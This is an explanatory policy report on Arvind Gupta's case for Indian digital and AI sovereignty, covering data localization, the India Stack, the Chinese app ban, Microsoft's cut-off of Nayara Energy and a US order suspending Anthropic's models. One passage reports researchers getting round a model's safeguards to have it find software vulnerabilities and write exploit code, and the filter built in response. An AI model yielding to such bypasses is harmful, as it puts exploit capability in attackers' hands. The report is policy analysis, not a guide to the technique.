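# Arvind Gupta's case for Indian AI sovereignty, data localization and domestic compute

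## Arvind Gupta's idea of digital sovereignty

Arvind Gupta is an Indian technologist and policy advocate who co-founded and heads the Digital India Foundation, a technology policy group in New Delhi. He argues that India must control the data, infrastructure and software its critical sectors depend on, and calls artificial intelligence (AI) the new battleground. This goal is commonly called digital sovereignty, a country's ability to keep its essential digital systems running and under its own rules, whatever foreign firms or states decide. AI sovereignty is a country's control over the data, computing power and models it relies on for AI.

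Gupta's fullest statement of the case is *Arvind Gupta* (2026), a podcast interview of nearly an hour that Peter Slezkine conducted for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Gupta gives round numbers and cites no studies, so many of his claims need checking against other evidence.

Gupta is easy to confuse with another Arvind Gupta, who served as India's deputy national security adviser and heads the Vivekananda International Foundation, and with Sunil Gupta, who runs the data-centre company Yotta.

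### Career and interests

Gupta took over the information technology department of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in 2010, when the party was in opposition, and helped lead Narendra Modi's digital campaign for the 2014 general election. The campaign team collected data on India's roughly 1.1 million polling booths and used it to pick candidates and to fit messages to local languages and grievances. Its online fundraising also showed where the volunteers were, and it used 3D holograms to show Modi at rallies. The BJP won 282 seats, the first single-party majority in thirty years. Gupta says technology got the credit for at least a third of that victory, but doesn't explain how the figure was calculated.

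Gupta is usually said to have held the party post from 2010 to 2017, and he accepted those dates in the interview. Sources disagree about the later years. According to ThePrint's *Why BJP has replaced Amit Malviya as party's IT cell chief*, the BJP put Malviya in charge of its IT and social media in 2015 "along with Arvind Gupta", but according to Business Standard's *Amit Malviya, BJP's digital messenger*, Gupta had lost the job by the middle of that year. In November 2017, Gupta still gave his title as the party's head of technology in Harvard Business Review's *How India Is Moving Toward a Digital-First Economy*, which he wrote with the economist Philip Auerswald. Perhaps Malviya took the social media work and Gupta kept the rest.

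Gupta's full-time government post was chief executive of MyGov, an official website where citizens discuss policy and take on small public tasks. He probably started after the November 2017 article, which mentions only his party role, and he left in July 2019, according to Business Standard's *Arvind Gupta completes tenure as MyGov CEO* (2019).

Outside government, Gupta was a founding member of iSPIRT, the industry think tank that, according to *Stack is the New Black* (2024), first developed the concept of the India Stack. Much of Gupta's argument rests on the India Stack, which is India's shared public software for identity, payments and consent-based data sharing. The identity layer is Aadhaar, a biometric system that lets banks check new customers electronically instead of on paper. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) moves money between accounts at different banks. A consent layer,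 the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), lets customers share their financial records with others, such as lenders.

According to Zee Business' *India moves into future at an unprecedented rate*, Gupta and Auerswald described a new telecoms company that used the stack to sign up 108 million customers in 170 days for under a dollar each, compared with the $25 the industry had been paying. Official figures also support Gupta's claim that UPI now handles 22 billion transactions a month. *Digital India 2.0* (2026) gives a yearly total of about 242 billion, an average of 20 billion a month, and the monthly number has been rising.

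Gupta says he worked on the stack both inside government and as an outside volunteer, helping to decide what went into it and how the state would use it. *Digital transformation in a large democracy* dates the project's beginning to around 2009, with the identity programme, five years before Modi took office.

Gupta holds several current positions tied to the same system. The NPS Trust's *Dr. Arvind Gupta* lists Gupta as a trustee of that body, part of India's national pension system, from January 2026. It also lists seats on the investment committee of a state fund for start-ups and on the advisory council of the Open Network for Digital Commerce, a public-private e-commerce network. Gupta's doctoral research used UPI as its case study. Gupta also has private interests as an adviser to a venture capital firm and a co-founder of start-ups including apnaPay, according to Kalaari Capital's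 *Dr Arvind Gupta*.

All this means that Gupta knows a lot about how the India Stack came about but also has a stake in how well it is seen to work. His writing on demonetization is a representative example. In November 2016 the government withdrew 86% of India's banknotes by value. A year later, Gupta and Auerswald called this a threshold moment in the country's digital transformation, while acknowledging that others saw a calamity. In May 2019, when Gupta was running a government platform, *The Ups and Downs of India's Digital Transformation* (Gupta and Auerswald 2019) conceded that many Indians still relied on cash, but estimated that the economy was using $33 billion less of it than it would have without the policy. They calculated the figure by extending the 20-year growth trend of currency and subtracting the actual amount. This attributes the whole gap to demonetization, including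 whatever share cheap smartphones and UPI would have produced anyway.

Gupta does not speak for the government. He left the MyGov post in 2019, and he takes a softer line than the prime minister on at least one important point, how much India must build for itself.

### What has to keep working, and who controls it

Under Gupta's definition of digital sovereignty, Indian banks should keep operating even if a conflict in the Middle East cuts the data links between India and the United States. For critical sectors, he told the Stimson Center, "we need to be dependent on ourselves". Finance is the leading example.

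Everything a bank needs from hour to hour must then be within India's reach: the data centres, the cloud software that runs on them, the applications, the engineers who maintain it all and the customers' records. Gupta would let a copy of the records go abroad for analysis if another stays in India. He also wants the records kept in India so that investigators of fraud or money laundering can examine them without asking a foreign company's permission.

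Gupta also wants India to have control over hardware. He wants the country either to make the chips used in cars, refrigerators and televisions or to certify that they contain no malware or backdoors, which are hidden means of access. He takes the same view of telecoms, where he says India has built a 5G network without any Chinese technology. India's ban on Chinese apps, which began in 2020, is part of the same effort to remove suppliers that Gupta does not trust.

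Gupta accepts software written by Indian companies or by global companies working in India, so long as final control of the whole stack lies "either with that business or with the government". The phrase "that business" is ambiguous, but Gupta presumably means the Indian bank or firm that runs the service, since giving a foreign supplier final control would defeat the purpose. He claims only "good control" for India, and expressly not absolute control. Prime Minister Modi asked for more in an Independence Day speech quoted in ICRIER's *How should India shape digital sovereignty*, saying of technologies from operating systems to AI that "everything should be our own".

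Gupta's version is the more practical of the two, but it combines continuity of service, freedom from tampering and legal authority, and a system can meet one of these aims without meeting the others. On legal authority, Gupta's rule is simply that what India forbids must not happen in India. An imported chip may pass every test for backdoors, but its maker can still refuse to sell the next batch. A data centre in Mumbai may obey every Indian court order while running on software that a foreign owner could stop supporting at any time. Gupta does not say which aim should take priority when money is short.

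Gupta also does not say what should happen when the business and the government disagree, or when citizens object to both. Vipra (2024) treats this as the central issue in *What Would a People-centred AI Policy for India Look Like?*, arguing that a government's freedom to impose its wishes on its own people is the wrong measure of digital sovereignty. *The Govtech Stack* uses India as a case study for a related argument that debates about sovereignty must also cover the harm governments do with technology they build or buy. Gupta's definition guards against foreign companies and states but sets no standard that an Indian ministry could fail to meet.

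### A score out of 100

On a 0-to-100 scale of technology sovereignty, Gupta puts India at 40 to 50 and the United States at about 60. Gupta considers 90 or above the realistic goal, since no country reaches 100. According to Gupta, the United States falls short because Taiwan makes the hardware, using lenses from Korea and Japan and machines from the Netherlands, and because some of the talent works in India, at multinational companies' engineering centres.

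The AI policy researcher Maya Sherman also said, in Shaastra's *No country is fully sovereign in AI* (2026), that no nation has yet achieved full sovereignty in AI and that in practice states manage their dependencies.

The numbers are harder to accept, because Gupta gives no method for them. A score of this kind needs a list of layers, a weight for each and a rule for combining them. Under a simple average, a country that fully controls four of five equally weighted layers but has no control over the fifth, chips, scores 80, not far from Gupta's target. But Gupta's own test is whether a bank keeps working after a cut-off, and a system that needs all five layers is only as safe as the weakest of them. If the score is instead that of the weakest layer, the same country gets 0. The result also depends on the period considered, since a bank that loses its cloud provider may stop within hours,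 whereas one that cannot buy new chips can run for years on the old ones. Depending on such choices, the gap of 10 to 20 points between India and the United States could vanish or grow several times over.

The scale also covers technology as a whole. Gupta gives no separate figure for AI, so 40 to 50 is not an estimate of India's AI sovereignty. It is also unsettled what such an estimate would measure, since "sovereign AI" can refer to infrastructure, datasets, models, computing power or access to talent, as Tech Policy Press' *India's Search for Digital Sovereignty* points out.

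A group in Delhi has begun working on how to measure AI sovereignty. IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (December 2026) reported on a roundtable that the Chintan Research Foundation and the law firm Ikigai Law had convened to draft a taxonomy for policy, procurement and investment. A review of 55 central-government documents found no definition of AI or technological sovereignty, no criteria and no roadmap. In a March 2026 memorandum on choosing cloud services, the IT ministry pointed to "sovereign cloud providers" for sensitive work without specifying what makes a provider sovereign.

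The participants agreed with Gupta that sovereignty comes in degrees and need not mean self-sufficiency. But Gupta gives a country one number, while they wanted to go layer by layer and ask whether India can operate each system securely, audit it, maintain it and, if necessary, replace it. They favoured audit rights, portability, installation on the user's own premises and the ability to switch suppliers. A regulator can check such things, including whether a bank can move its records to another provider.

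The roundtable also noted that rules based on nationality or location can raise prices and limit access to capacity, a drawback Gupta's account leaves out. It added that hosting an AI system in India does nothing to end dependence on imported graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. The organisers plan to turn the discussion into a report for the IT ministry. They have not produced scores to compare with Gupta's figure, so for now it is best taken as one insider's impression.

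### Data for development

Gupta contrasts India's approach with those of other powers. In Gupta's account, the American model is "data for capitalization", in which large companies turn data into profit. China's is data for surveillance, which Gupta amends to capitalism plus surveillance. India's is data for development, which means using technology to bring the poorest into the economy. Gupta jokingly adds a European model, data for regulation, which aims to make money out of big tech. Gupta describes the American and Chinese models as top-down and the Indian one as bottom-up.

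The contrast is common in Indian policy writing. Article 14's *Data Breach Is A Fact Of Life In An Increasingly Digital World* discusses a book by the lawyer Rahul Matthan, who contrasts India's approach with American laissez-faire and heavy European regulation. Ashish Bharadwaj, in Gateway House's *India's quest for sovereign AI* (2026), places India's approach between private American systems and state-led Chinese ones. Their agreement shows how popular the idea is, but it isn't evidence that India follows it in practice.

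There is some evidence. Gupta cites 550 million bank accounts that poor customers can hold with a zero balance, and Krishnan (2026), in *The 11 year legacy of digital India*, puts the state's direct payments to citizens through the identity system at 51.5 trillion rupees. Unlike a closed platform, the India Stack also lets other companies build on it, and Gupta would rather see 500 big start-ups on it than five or ten giants. The Delhi roundtable likewise identified publicly controlled, open infrastructure that others can build on as a template for AI.

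But India uses its data for more than development. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the state made enrolment in Aadhaar a requirement for social services, then gradually opened the system to business to create a mass consumer market. Gupta's first example of a use for Indian data, better credit scoring, serves lenders as well as borrowers. Gupta insists that India could not be more different from China on surveillance, yet Arora (2019), in *Benign dataveillance*, found enough in common between Aadhaar and a Chinese scheme to study them together as new data-driven models of governance. Vipra also counts surveillance among the Indian government's ideological commitments. The 2014 campaign, which had data on every polling booth, fits none of Gupta's categories.

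The American label is too simple as well, and Gupta partly concedes this when he says that Washington and California now decide together how American technology companies operate. The labels describe what each system's admirers or critics take its purpose to be, and are poor guides to what governments and companies do with data.

Gupta's term "bottom-up" is nearly the opposite of how he described India in 2017. In their Harvard Business Review article that year, he and Auerswald presented the country as a unique story of "government-led digital disruption". Their leading example was a government payment system that grew from 100,000 transactions a month to 76 million within a year of demonetization, in which the government itself took cash out of circulation. The AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy* likewise describes India's drive for self-reliance as rooted in a state-centric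 approach to important industries. Gupta's two descriptions are compatible if "bottom-up" refers to the people the technology is supposed to reach and the firms that may build on it. The term does not describe who made the decisions, which "government-led" describes more accurately.

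## Dependence on foreign platforms and AI models

Gupta told the Stimson Center that "big tech is nobody's friend". He regards Chinese technology companies as extensions of the Chinese state, and thinks India has handled American companies well so far by insisting on its own priorities. He cites Russia as a country that relied too heavily on American technology before it invaded Ukraine and "paid the price for that".

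Gupta also complains that social media platforms have promoted some content and held back other content to suit their own leanings. He thinks they should neither judge content nor accelerate its spread. India had a large campaign for net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and Gupta wants a similar rule for social media.

The comparison with internet providers is limited because a provider can carry all traffic on equal terms, but a social media feed has to put some posts above others. Gupta does not say what a neutral ranking would look like. He does expect platforms to obey India's takedown rules, which he says cover national security, the public interest, market manipulation and harm to democracy. These categories are broad, and the government has used its powers against critics. Chakravorti, in *The folly of an 'atmanirbhar' internet* (the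 Hindi word means self-reliant), recalled that the government told Twitter to block 500 accounts, some of which belonged to journalists, activists and opposition politicians. Twitter complied but later reversed its decision, which a platform with no opinion of its own presumably would not have done. It then received a non-compliance notice, and police raided its Delhi offices in May 2021.

### Chinese apps and 5G equipment

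Gupta says that India banned all Chinese platforms in June 2020: "Not one, but all." But the first order, on 29 June, blocked only the 59 apps listed by Firstpost, including TikTok, Weibo and CamScanner. By July the number had reached 106, with about 250 more reportedly under review, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *To Ban or Not to Ban* (2020). In October, Rajpurohit and Dangi put it at 247 in *Is India’s Ban on TikTok and other Apps Justified* (2020). The ban still covered only apps the government had named, and ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, pointed out that Chinese companies already had a significant presence in India's technology market. Later in the interview, Gupta says more accurately that India has "removed certain players from the Chinese side".

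In this case India cut off its own access, using section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the government block public access to online information. Google and Apple reportedly removed the apps from their stores, so the ban depended partly on two American companies. Gupta says that 97 or 98% of Indian users are on Android, Google's operating system for phones. The ban reduced India's reliance on Chinese apps but not its much larger reliance on Android.

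TikTok was India's most popular app at the time, and the Lowy Institute described its Indian stars as collateral damage. ISAS reported that use of Indian alternatives surged within days. Viewers could therefore switch quickly, but creators had to rebuild their audiences. A short-video app is also much easier to replace than a bank's cloud software, so the episode is weak evidence that India could manage without foreign technology in critical sectors.

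It is hard to judge how much security India gained. The IT ministry alleged that the apps were secretly sending users' data to servers abroad, and TikTok denied sharing Indian users' information with any foreign government. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, complained that the government had published a press release but not the legal order, Inc42 reported. The Atlantic Council argued that broad appeals to "security" and "sovereignty" could not justify a complete ban, and that India had repeatedly failed to explain such decisions.

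Gupta also claims that India has built a complete 5G network "with no technology from China", and that it is still the cheapest in the world. When the telecom department approved 5G trials in May 2021, the equipment makers it named were Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and India's state-run C-DOT, while the operator Reliance Jio was to test its own technology. None of these is Chinese, so Gupta is probably right about the main suppliers. But he also makes the much stronger claim that there are no Chinese components. A radio unit from a European or Korean company can contain parts made in China, and only an audit of the equipment could rule that out. Gupta does not cite one. India still buys much of its network from abroad, though from companies it trusts more.

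### Russia after the invasion of Ukraine

Gupta concludes from Russia's loss of American services after February 2022 that the country should have acted against foreign platforms earlier and "more aggressively", though he adds that this is for Russia to decide. He does not say which services Russia lost or how much harm the loss did.

This treats two kinds of loss as one. Foreign governments and companies imposed sanctions and silenced Russian state media, but the Russian government blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, as Chakravorti described in March 2022, and had begun slowing Twitter down about a year earlier. Blocking the platforms sooner would have cut Russians off from them earlier without preventing the sanctions or the silencing of state media. Russia also had domestic media to replace the platforms. These kept running throughout, but they did not give ordinary Russians reliable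 news and showed no pictures of the ruins of Mariupol.

Payments are a better example for Gupta. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then India's junior IT minister, was confident that the country could carry on if it were cut off from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international transfers. That is plausible for payments inside India, where UPI already moves money between banks. But an Indian system can replace SWIFT for payments abroad only if foreign banks agree to use it.

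Gupta says that the sanctions on Russia also hurt Indian technology companies, which had to drop their Russian clients, and that a company with American funding may be barred from taking Russian money or customers. These companies depended on foreign capital and markets, so Indian data centres and software would not have helped them.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

In July 2025, Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, India's second-largest private oil refiner, from its cloud services, Microsoft 365, Teams and Outlook, according to Business Today. Samvada World explained that Nayara is registered in India but has majority Russian investment, and that Microsoft acted after the European Union imposed new sanctions. The Indian government had no part in an American company's decision to apply European policy to an Indian refiner.

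Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services after a suspension of about a week. The quick reversal suggests that legal and public pressure can influence a company with a large business in India, although it is unclear how much the lawsuit mattered.

The Nayara case supports Gupta's warning better than Russia's does, since India had not invaded another country and was not the target of the sanctions. An Indian email and office software provider would have had less reason to follow European sanctions and could have kept Nayara's staff working. Storing the data in India would not have been enough, because a company locked out of its accounts cannot easily use its files, wherever they are. Nayara would also have needed its own usable copies and a second system ready to use them.

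### The US order on Anthropic's models

The most important example of dependence on foreign AI came just after Gupta's interview, which the Stimson Center published on 5 June 2026. On 9 June, the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals. Gupta gave the interview before the order and does not appear to have commented on it publicly since.

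Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

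The government was concerned about a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

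The controls lasted 18 days. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable to users worldwide on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Lutnick's letter also set conditions, which Sobhan (2026) describes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if the company does not meet these commitments or if circumstances change.

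Fable is on general sale again, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the latest version as available on Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Anthropic still restricts access to Mythos. It released an updated version in September only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

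The immediate damage to India was probably small. Fable had been out for three days, so few companies can have come to depend on it, and those that had could return to an older Claude model. An order covering all of Anthropic's models would be far more serious. Tata Consultancy Services, one of India's largest IT companies, has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 employees and to build products on it for banks, hospitals and governments. Gupta's test is whether a bank would keep working, and under the June order it would. But the order showed that the US government can cut off foreign customers from an AI model within hours, and that the model's maker will comply even when it disagrees.

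Reactions in India were quick. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reported proposals for a $5 billion annual fund to build Indian AI, as well as calls to use open-source models instead. *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (Kumar) reported that the government had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. European politicians reacted similarly, and some called the American power to end access a "kill switch".

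Open models would have offered protection in this case. A company that had downloaded a model and ran it on its own computers could keep using it, whatever letter the developer received. One of the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. But using it would leave India relying on China, the country whose technology Gupta most wants to exclude. Sashikumaar Ganesan, who is building a scientific model in Bengaluru, also warned in Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) that developers release open models to improve their own products and may stop sharing new ones once they have learned enough. India would keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would gradually become outdated.

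### Isolation or trusted partners

The main objection to Gupta's position is that cutting foreign ties would harm India more than occasionally losing access. Yadav (2026) argues in *The fable lesson* that India lacks the computing power to match the best models and has no domestic chip industry to supply it, so trying to catch up would draw money away from building applications, which India does well. Yadav cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. He thinks India should use the size of this market as leverage, since no global AI company can ignore it.

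That leverage is limited. It gives Anthropic a reason to want Indian customers, and Anthropic did object to the June order, but the company complied the same day because the decision belonged to the Commerce Department. India would therefore have to use its market in negotiations with Washington, which has its own demands of India. Tech Policy Press identified trade negotiations as one of the forces pulling India away from technological sovereignty.

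Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, is more concerned with openness. His column, a reply to Chandrasekhar rather than Gupta, compared India's rules with Russia's. In February 2021, India required large platforms to appoint local officers, including a compliance officer who could face criminal charges over content. Russia was enforcing a similar "landing law" a year later. Chakravorti feared that a sovereign internet would make censorship easier, and saw something "profoundly wrong" in planning for the day India finds itself in Russia's position.

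The later cases weaken the second of these points. Nayara lost its software even though India had not become like Russia, and the order on Anthropic's models applied to citizens of America's closest allies. Contingency plans now look sensible for any country. The worry about censorship is harder to answer, because Gupta's definition of sovereignty puts no limits on the Indian government. He only contrasts India's democratic norms with China's.

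Gupta says he isn't proposing isolation. He wants India to be a "partner in resilience" with the West through friendshoring, which means moving supply chains to politically friendly countries. He says India can be trusted because it does not put backdoors or malware in what it makes. By his own figures, India would also lose a lot by withdrawing, since about 85% of the Indian IT industry's work is for customers abroad and the industry directly employs around five million people.

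Under the TRUST initiative, the leaders of India and the United States committed to building trusted supply chains for semiconductors and critical minerals (Bhandari, 2025, *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative*).

But Gupta presents friendshoring mostly as a reason for other countries to rely on India. He pays less attention to whether India can rely on them. The TRUST commitment was more than a year old when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut out all foreign nationals, and the order made no exception for Indians. A friendly government can still put its own security first, and Gupta's remark about big tech arguably applies to states too. He advises company boards to have a plan B for sudden changes in US visa policy, and that advice would serve India better here than trust alone.

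One project combines partnership with a fallback of this kind. BharatGen, a government-funded Indian AI initiative, has joined Project Tapestry, in which seven countries are jointly developing models that none could build alone. Each partner keeps ownership of its data and computing power and can train its own version of the shared model. BharatGen's founding director, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, told Shaastra that the goal is "not to wall off India's AI from the world". If another partner pulled out, India would still have its data, its computers and any version of the model it had trained by then.

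## Keeping Indian data in India

Gupta wants control of data for three reasons: continuity if links abroad fail, access for investigators of fraud and money laundering, and value for Indian consumers. He told the Stimson Center that big tech will find ways to make money from whatever data people hand over, and that he wants consumers to benefit instead.

Governments usually control data through data localization, a legal requirement to store, and sometimes process, certain data inside the country. A weaker form, called mirroring, requires companies to keep a copy in India but allows them to hold another abroad.

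Signed columns by Gupta from the debates over the 2018, 2019 and 2023 data protection texts are hard to find. He was running MyGov when the first draft came out, and that government post may have kept him from commenting. The evidence for his views on data therefore comes almost entirely from the 2026 interview, which he gave after Parliament had settled the main questions.

### The Reserve Bank's rule on payment data

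In April 2018 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, gave payment companies six months to move all their payment data into systems "only in India". Its stated purpose was "unfettered access" for supervision, according to Scroll.in's *Payments can be processed abroad but data should be stored in India*. That purpose is close to Gupta's point about investigators and has little to do with continuity.

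The Reserve Bank of India later answered companies' questions about the rule in *Storage of Payment System Data*. The rule applies to every bank operating in India, to card schemes, and to the gateways and outside vendors that handle payments for them. They must store the full record of each transaction, including the customer's name and phone number, both parties' account details, any PIN or password, and the time and amount.

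Companies may still process payments abroad, but they must bring the data back to India and delete it from the foreign system within one business day or 24 hours of processing, whichever comes first. If a customer later disputes the payment, the company has to fetch the record from India. A foreign regulator may see the data only with the RBI's approval.

There are two main exceptions. When a payment crosses the border, the company may also keep a copy of the Indian part abroad. Foreign banks that already had permission to hold banking data abroad may continue to, except for data on payments within India.

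Gupta describes a looser rule that lets companies mirror financial data abroad for analytics. If a shopper in Pune pays a local shop by card and the card network processes the payment in Singapore, the rule he describes would let the network keep a copy there to improve its fraud detection. The RBI's rule requires the network to delete that copy within a day. Gupta may have been thinking of the exceptions, or of financial data in general, but his statement is wrong for ordinary domestic payments.

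The RBI's rule strictly limits where payment data is stored but does little to keep payments running during a cut-off. If a payment network relies on computers in Singapore, a severed cable stops new payments even though every old record is safe in India. To keep operating, a payment company needs working software and computers in India, and a spare copy of the data abroad wouldn't interfere with that. Mirroring the data and processing payments in India would therefore serve Gupta's purpose better than the RBI's rule, which requires storage in India but allows processing abroad.

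### The retreat from broad localization

Rajmohan (2025) recounts in *Data Localization* that India's general data protection law moved in the opposite direction. In 2018 a government-appointed committee under Justice B. N. Srikrishna proposed that companies keep a copy of all personal data in India and process "critical" personal data only there.

Under the government's 2019 bill, most personal data could leave India freely. Companies could send "sensitive" data abroad on certain conditions but also had to store it in India. Critical data had to stay in India except in very limited circumstances, and the government would decide what counted as critical. The government later withdrew the bill, and in 2022 it published a draft that allowed transfers only to countries on an approved list.

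The final law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (DPDP Act), reversed that approach by letting companies send personal data to any country unless the government restricts transfers to it. *Section 16 in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* also preserves stricter rules in other laws. The RBI's payment rule therefore still applies, as do several others, including the storage rules Rajmohan lists for insurers from 2015 and for companies under the securities regulator from 2023.

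The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), issued in November, allow the government to bring back localization. On the recommendations of a committee it appoints, the government can specify personal data that "significant data fiduciaries" may not transfer out of India, along with the traffic data showing where it went. A data fiduciary is any company or body that decides why and how to process personal data, and the government chooses which ones are significant.

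Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), the government's summary, describes this as "local storage where needed". The rule is stricter than that phrase suggests, because it bans the transfer itself, which rules out keeping even a copy abroad. Here the government has taken a power that goes further than Gupta's proposal. Rajmohan, a lawyer at the Internet Freedom Foundation, had objected to the same power in the draft rules because it lets the executive decide which data must be localized and by whom.

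The law is also coming into force slowly. The sections setting up the Data Protection Board, which will enforce it, took effect on 13 November 2025. Registration of consent managers, companies that let people control how their data is shared, followed a year later. Most of the rest, including companies' duties, transfer rules and penalties, starts on 13 May 2027.

The Board's first task is to approve the consent managers, but the government had not named any of its members when applications opened, according to Rijo (2026), in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor*. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, also questioned whether the Board was prepared. For now, India has a strict rule for payment data and a general law whose limits on transfers do not yet apply.

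### DEPA and the loan example

DEPA, the India Stack's consent layer, offers another kind of control by restricting who can receive personal data. Gupta gives the example of a customer who shares personal data with bank A to get better credit. Bank A may not then "tie up with Google" and pass the data on.

The 2025 rules contain a similar example, which shows the steps:

1. A bank asks a customer, through a consent manager's platform, for her account statement.
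2. Her account is at a second bank. She gives her consent on the platform and instructs that bank to send the statement.
3. The second bank sends it to the first.

The consent manager must not be able to read the statement. It keeps a record, for at least seven years, of the consent the customer gave, refused or withdrew, and it has to avoid conflicts of interest with the banks. Only companies incorporated in India with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees can register, IANS reported.

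*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* sets the lender's duties. It limits consent to a stated purpose and to the data that purpose requires. In the Act's example, a telemedicine app asks for a patient's phone contacts. Even if the patient agrees, the consent does not cover the contacts, because the service does not need them. By the same reasoning, a lender can use the statement to assess the loan but cannot sell it to an advertiser. The customer can also withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. Once penalties begin, a breach of this kind could cost the lender up to 500 million rupees.

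Gupta overstates the protection slightly. The lender may hire Google to store or analyse the statement on its behalf, if there is a contract and the lender remains responsible. The lender may also ask the customer for separate permission to share her data for marketing. The Act requires consent to be free and unconditional, but a customer who urgently needs a loan may accept whatever appears on the screen, and DEPA can record her consent without ensuring that it is free.

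To improve credit scoring, Gupta wants lenders to use "alternate data, not just financial data", and he has said that some of it, such as location, is sensitive. This creates a further difficulty, because the purpose limit protects borrowers less when lenders can claim to need more kinds of data.

None of these safeguards depends on where the statement is stored. A lender could obey a localization rule by keeping it in Mumbai and still betray the customer by selling it to an Indian data broker. It could also keep the statement in Singapore and use it only for the loan, which the Act permits unless the government restricts transfers there. If the aim is to give consumers the benefit of their data, DEPA's rules on how data is used matter more than localization rules on where it is stored.

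### Investigators and American law

The Carnegie Endowment's *How Would Data Localization Benefit India?* (2021) found that storing data in India does not by itself give Indian police access to it. American companies hold much of the data and must obey American law. This limits the value of localization for investigations, the purpose for which it looks most useful.

If Indian police want the content of someone's messages from an American company, they generally have to use a mutual legal assistance treaty. The US Justice Department reviews the request, a prosecutor takes it to a federal judge, and the company hands over the data only if the judge agrees. This takes about ten months on average. The US Stored Communications Act bars American companies from giving content to foreign governments without the required process, even if the servers are in India. The companies can volunteer less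 sensitive information, such as subscriber details.

The same law lets American investigators demand any data in a US company's "possession, custody or control", whatever country it is stored in. A US court could therefore obtain a file from an American company's server in Mumbai even if the Indian police could not.

Carnegie scored nine policy designs on how well they would help law enforcement. Speed of access counted for 50% of the score and the range of data for 31%. The risks of foreign companies leaving and foreign governments retaliating made up the rest. The system India had in 2021, with few general restrictions and slow treaty requests, got 3 out of 10 for speed, 6 for range and 9 for each risk. Its weighted total was 507 out of 1,000, the lowest of the nine. The best designs combined light restrictions with international agreements on access.

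Carnegie bases the scores on its own judgments and presents them as indicative. Its legal argument is stronger than its ranking. Rajmohan opposes localization but accepts that it would help India avoid the delays of requesting data from abroad. That is not true of message content held by American companies, but it may be true of European companies, since Carnegie found no equivalent bar in EU law.

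Gupta's examples, bank fraud and money laundering, are easier cases. An Indian bank has to answer to Indian regulators wherever it keeps its records, and it can hand over its files even if an American company hosts them. Foreign payment companies need the RBI's authorisation to operate and have to register in India to get it. Carnegie credits this licensing power for the RBI's ability to enforce its rule. Local storage still helps if a company stalls or the links abroad are down, but regulators need legal authority first.

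Localization is also weak protection against foreign surveillance, though preventing such surveillance is one of the Indian government's stated aims. A bank worried about American access would gain more by encrypting its files and keeping the keys itself than by moving the files to an American company's data centre in Mumbai. The 2025 rules also let the government set conditions on making Indian data available to foreign states. But an American company that received both an Indian order to withhold data and a US order to produce it would have to disobey one of them.

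### Growth and AI

The Srikrishna committee expected that storing data in India would help the country build an AI industry, but it is unclear how. An American platform that stores its users' data in Mumbai still controls that data, and Indian start-ups have no right to use it. Carnegie pointed out that India would need a separate law to make companies share data, and that such a law might not require localization.

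Sharing would also conflict with the consent Gupta praises. Rajmohan objects that start-ups, researchers and government bodies would gain access to people's personal data to build AI. Under the DPDP Act's purpose limit, a lender that received a bank statement for a loan could not use it to train a general AI model without new permission. The rules exempt research that meets certain standards, but do not specify whether commercial model training counts.

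Estimates of the economic cost vary with the type of localization. Rajmohan cites a 2014 study by the European Centre for International Political Economy, which found that an economy-wide requirement could cut India's GDP by 0.8% and domestic investment by 1.4%. The loss per worker would equal 11% of an average month's salary. India has not adopted a requirement that broad, so these figures are of little use in estimating the cost of the RBI's rule.

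Carnegie was more favourable to some forms of localization. It ranked local storage with processing allowed abroad as the best design for growth, because it would increase demand for Indian data centres. Mirroring, which Gupta prefers, would keep a backup in India but do less to build an industry. It would add little demand for data centres, since companies would keep their main storage wherever it was cheapest.

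The gains from stricter rules are uncertain. India imports much of the equipment that goes into data centres, and large multinationals can absorb the extra costs more easily than Indian start-ups. But fears that foreign companies would leave have not come true so far. Foreign investment in India reached a record in 2020, mostly in technology, even though localization rules already applied in some sectors and a broader bill was before Parliament.

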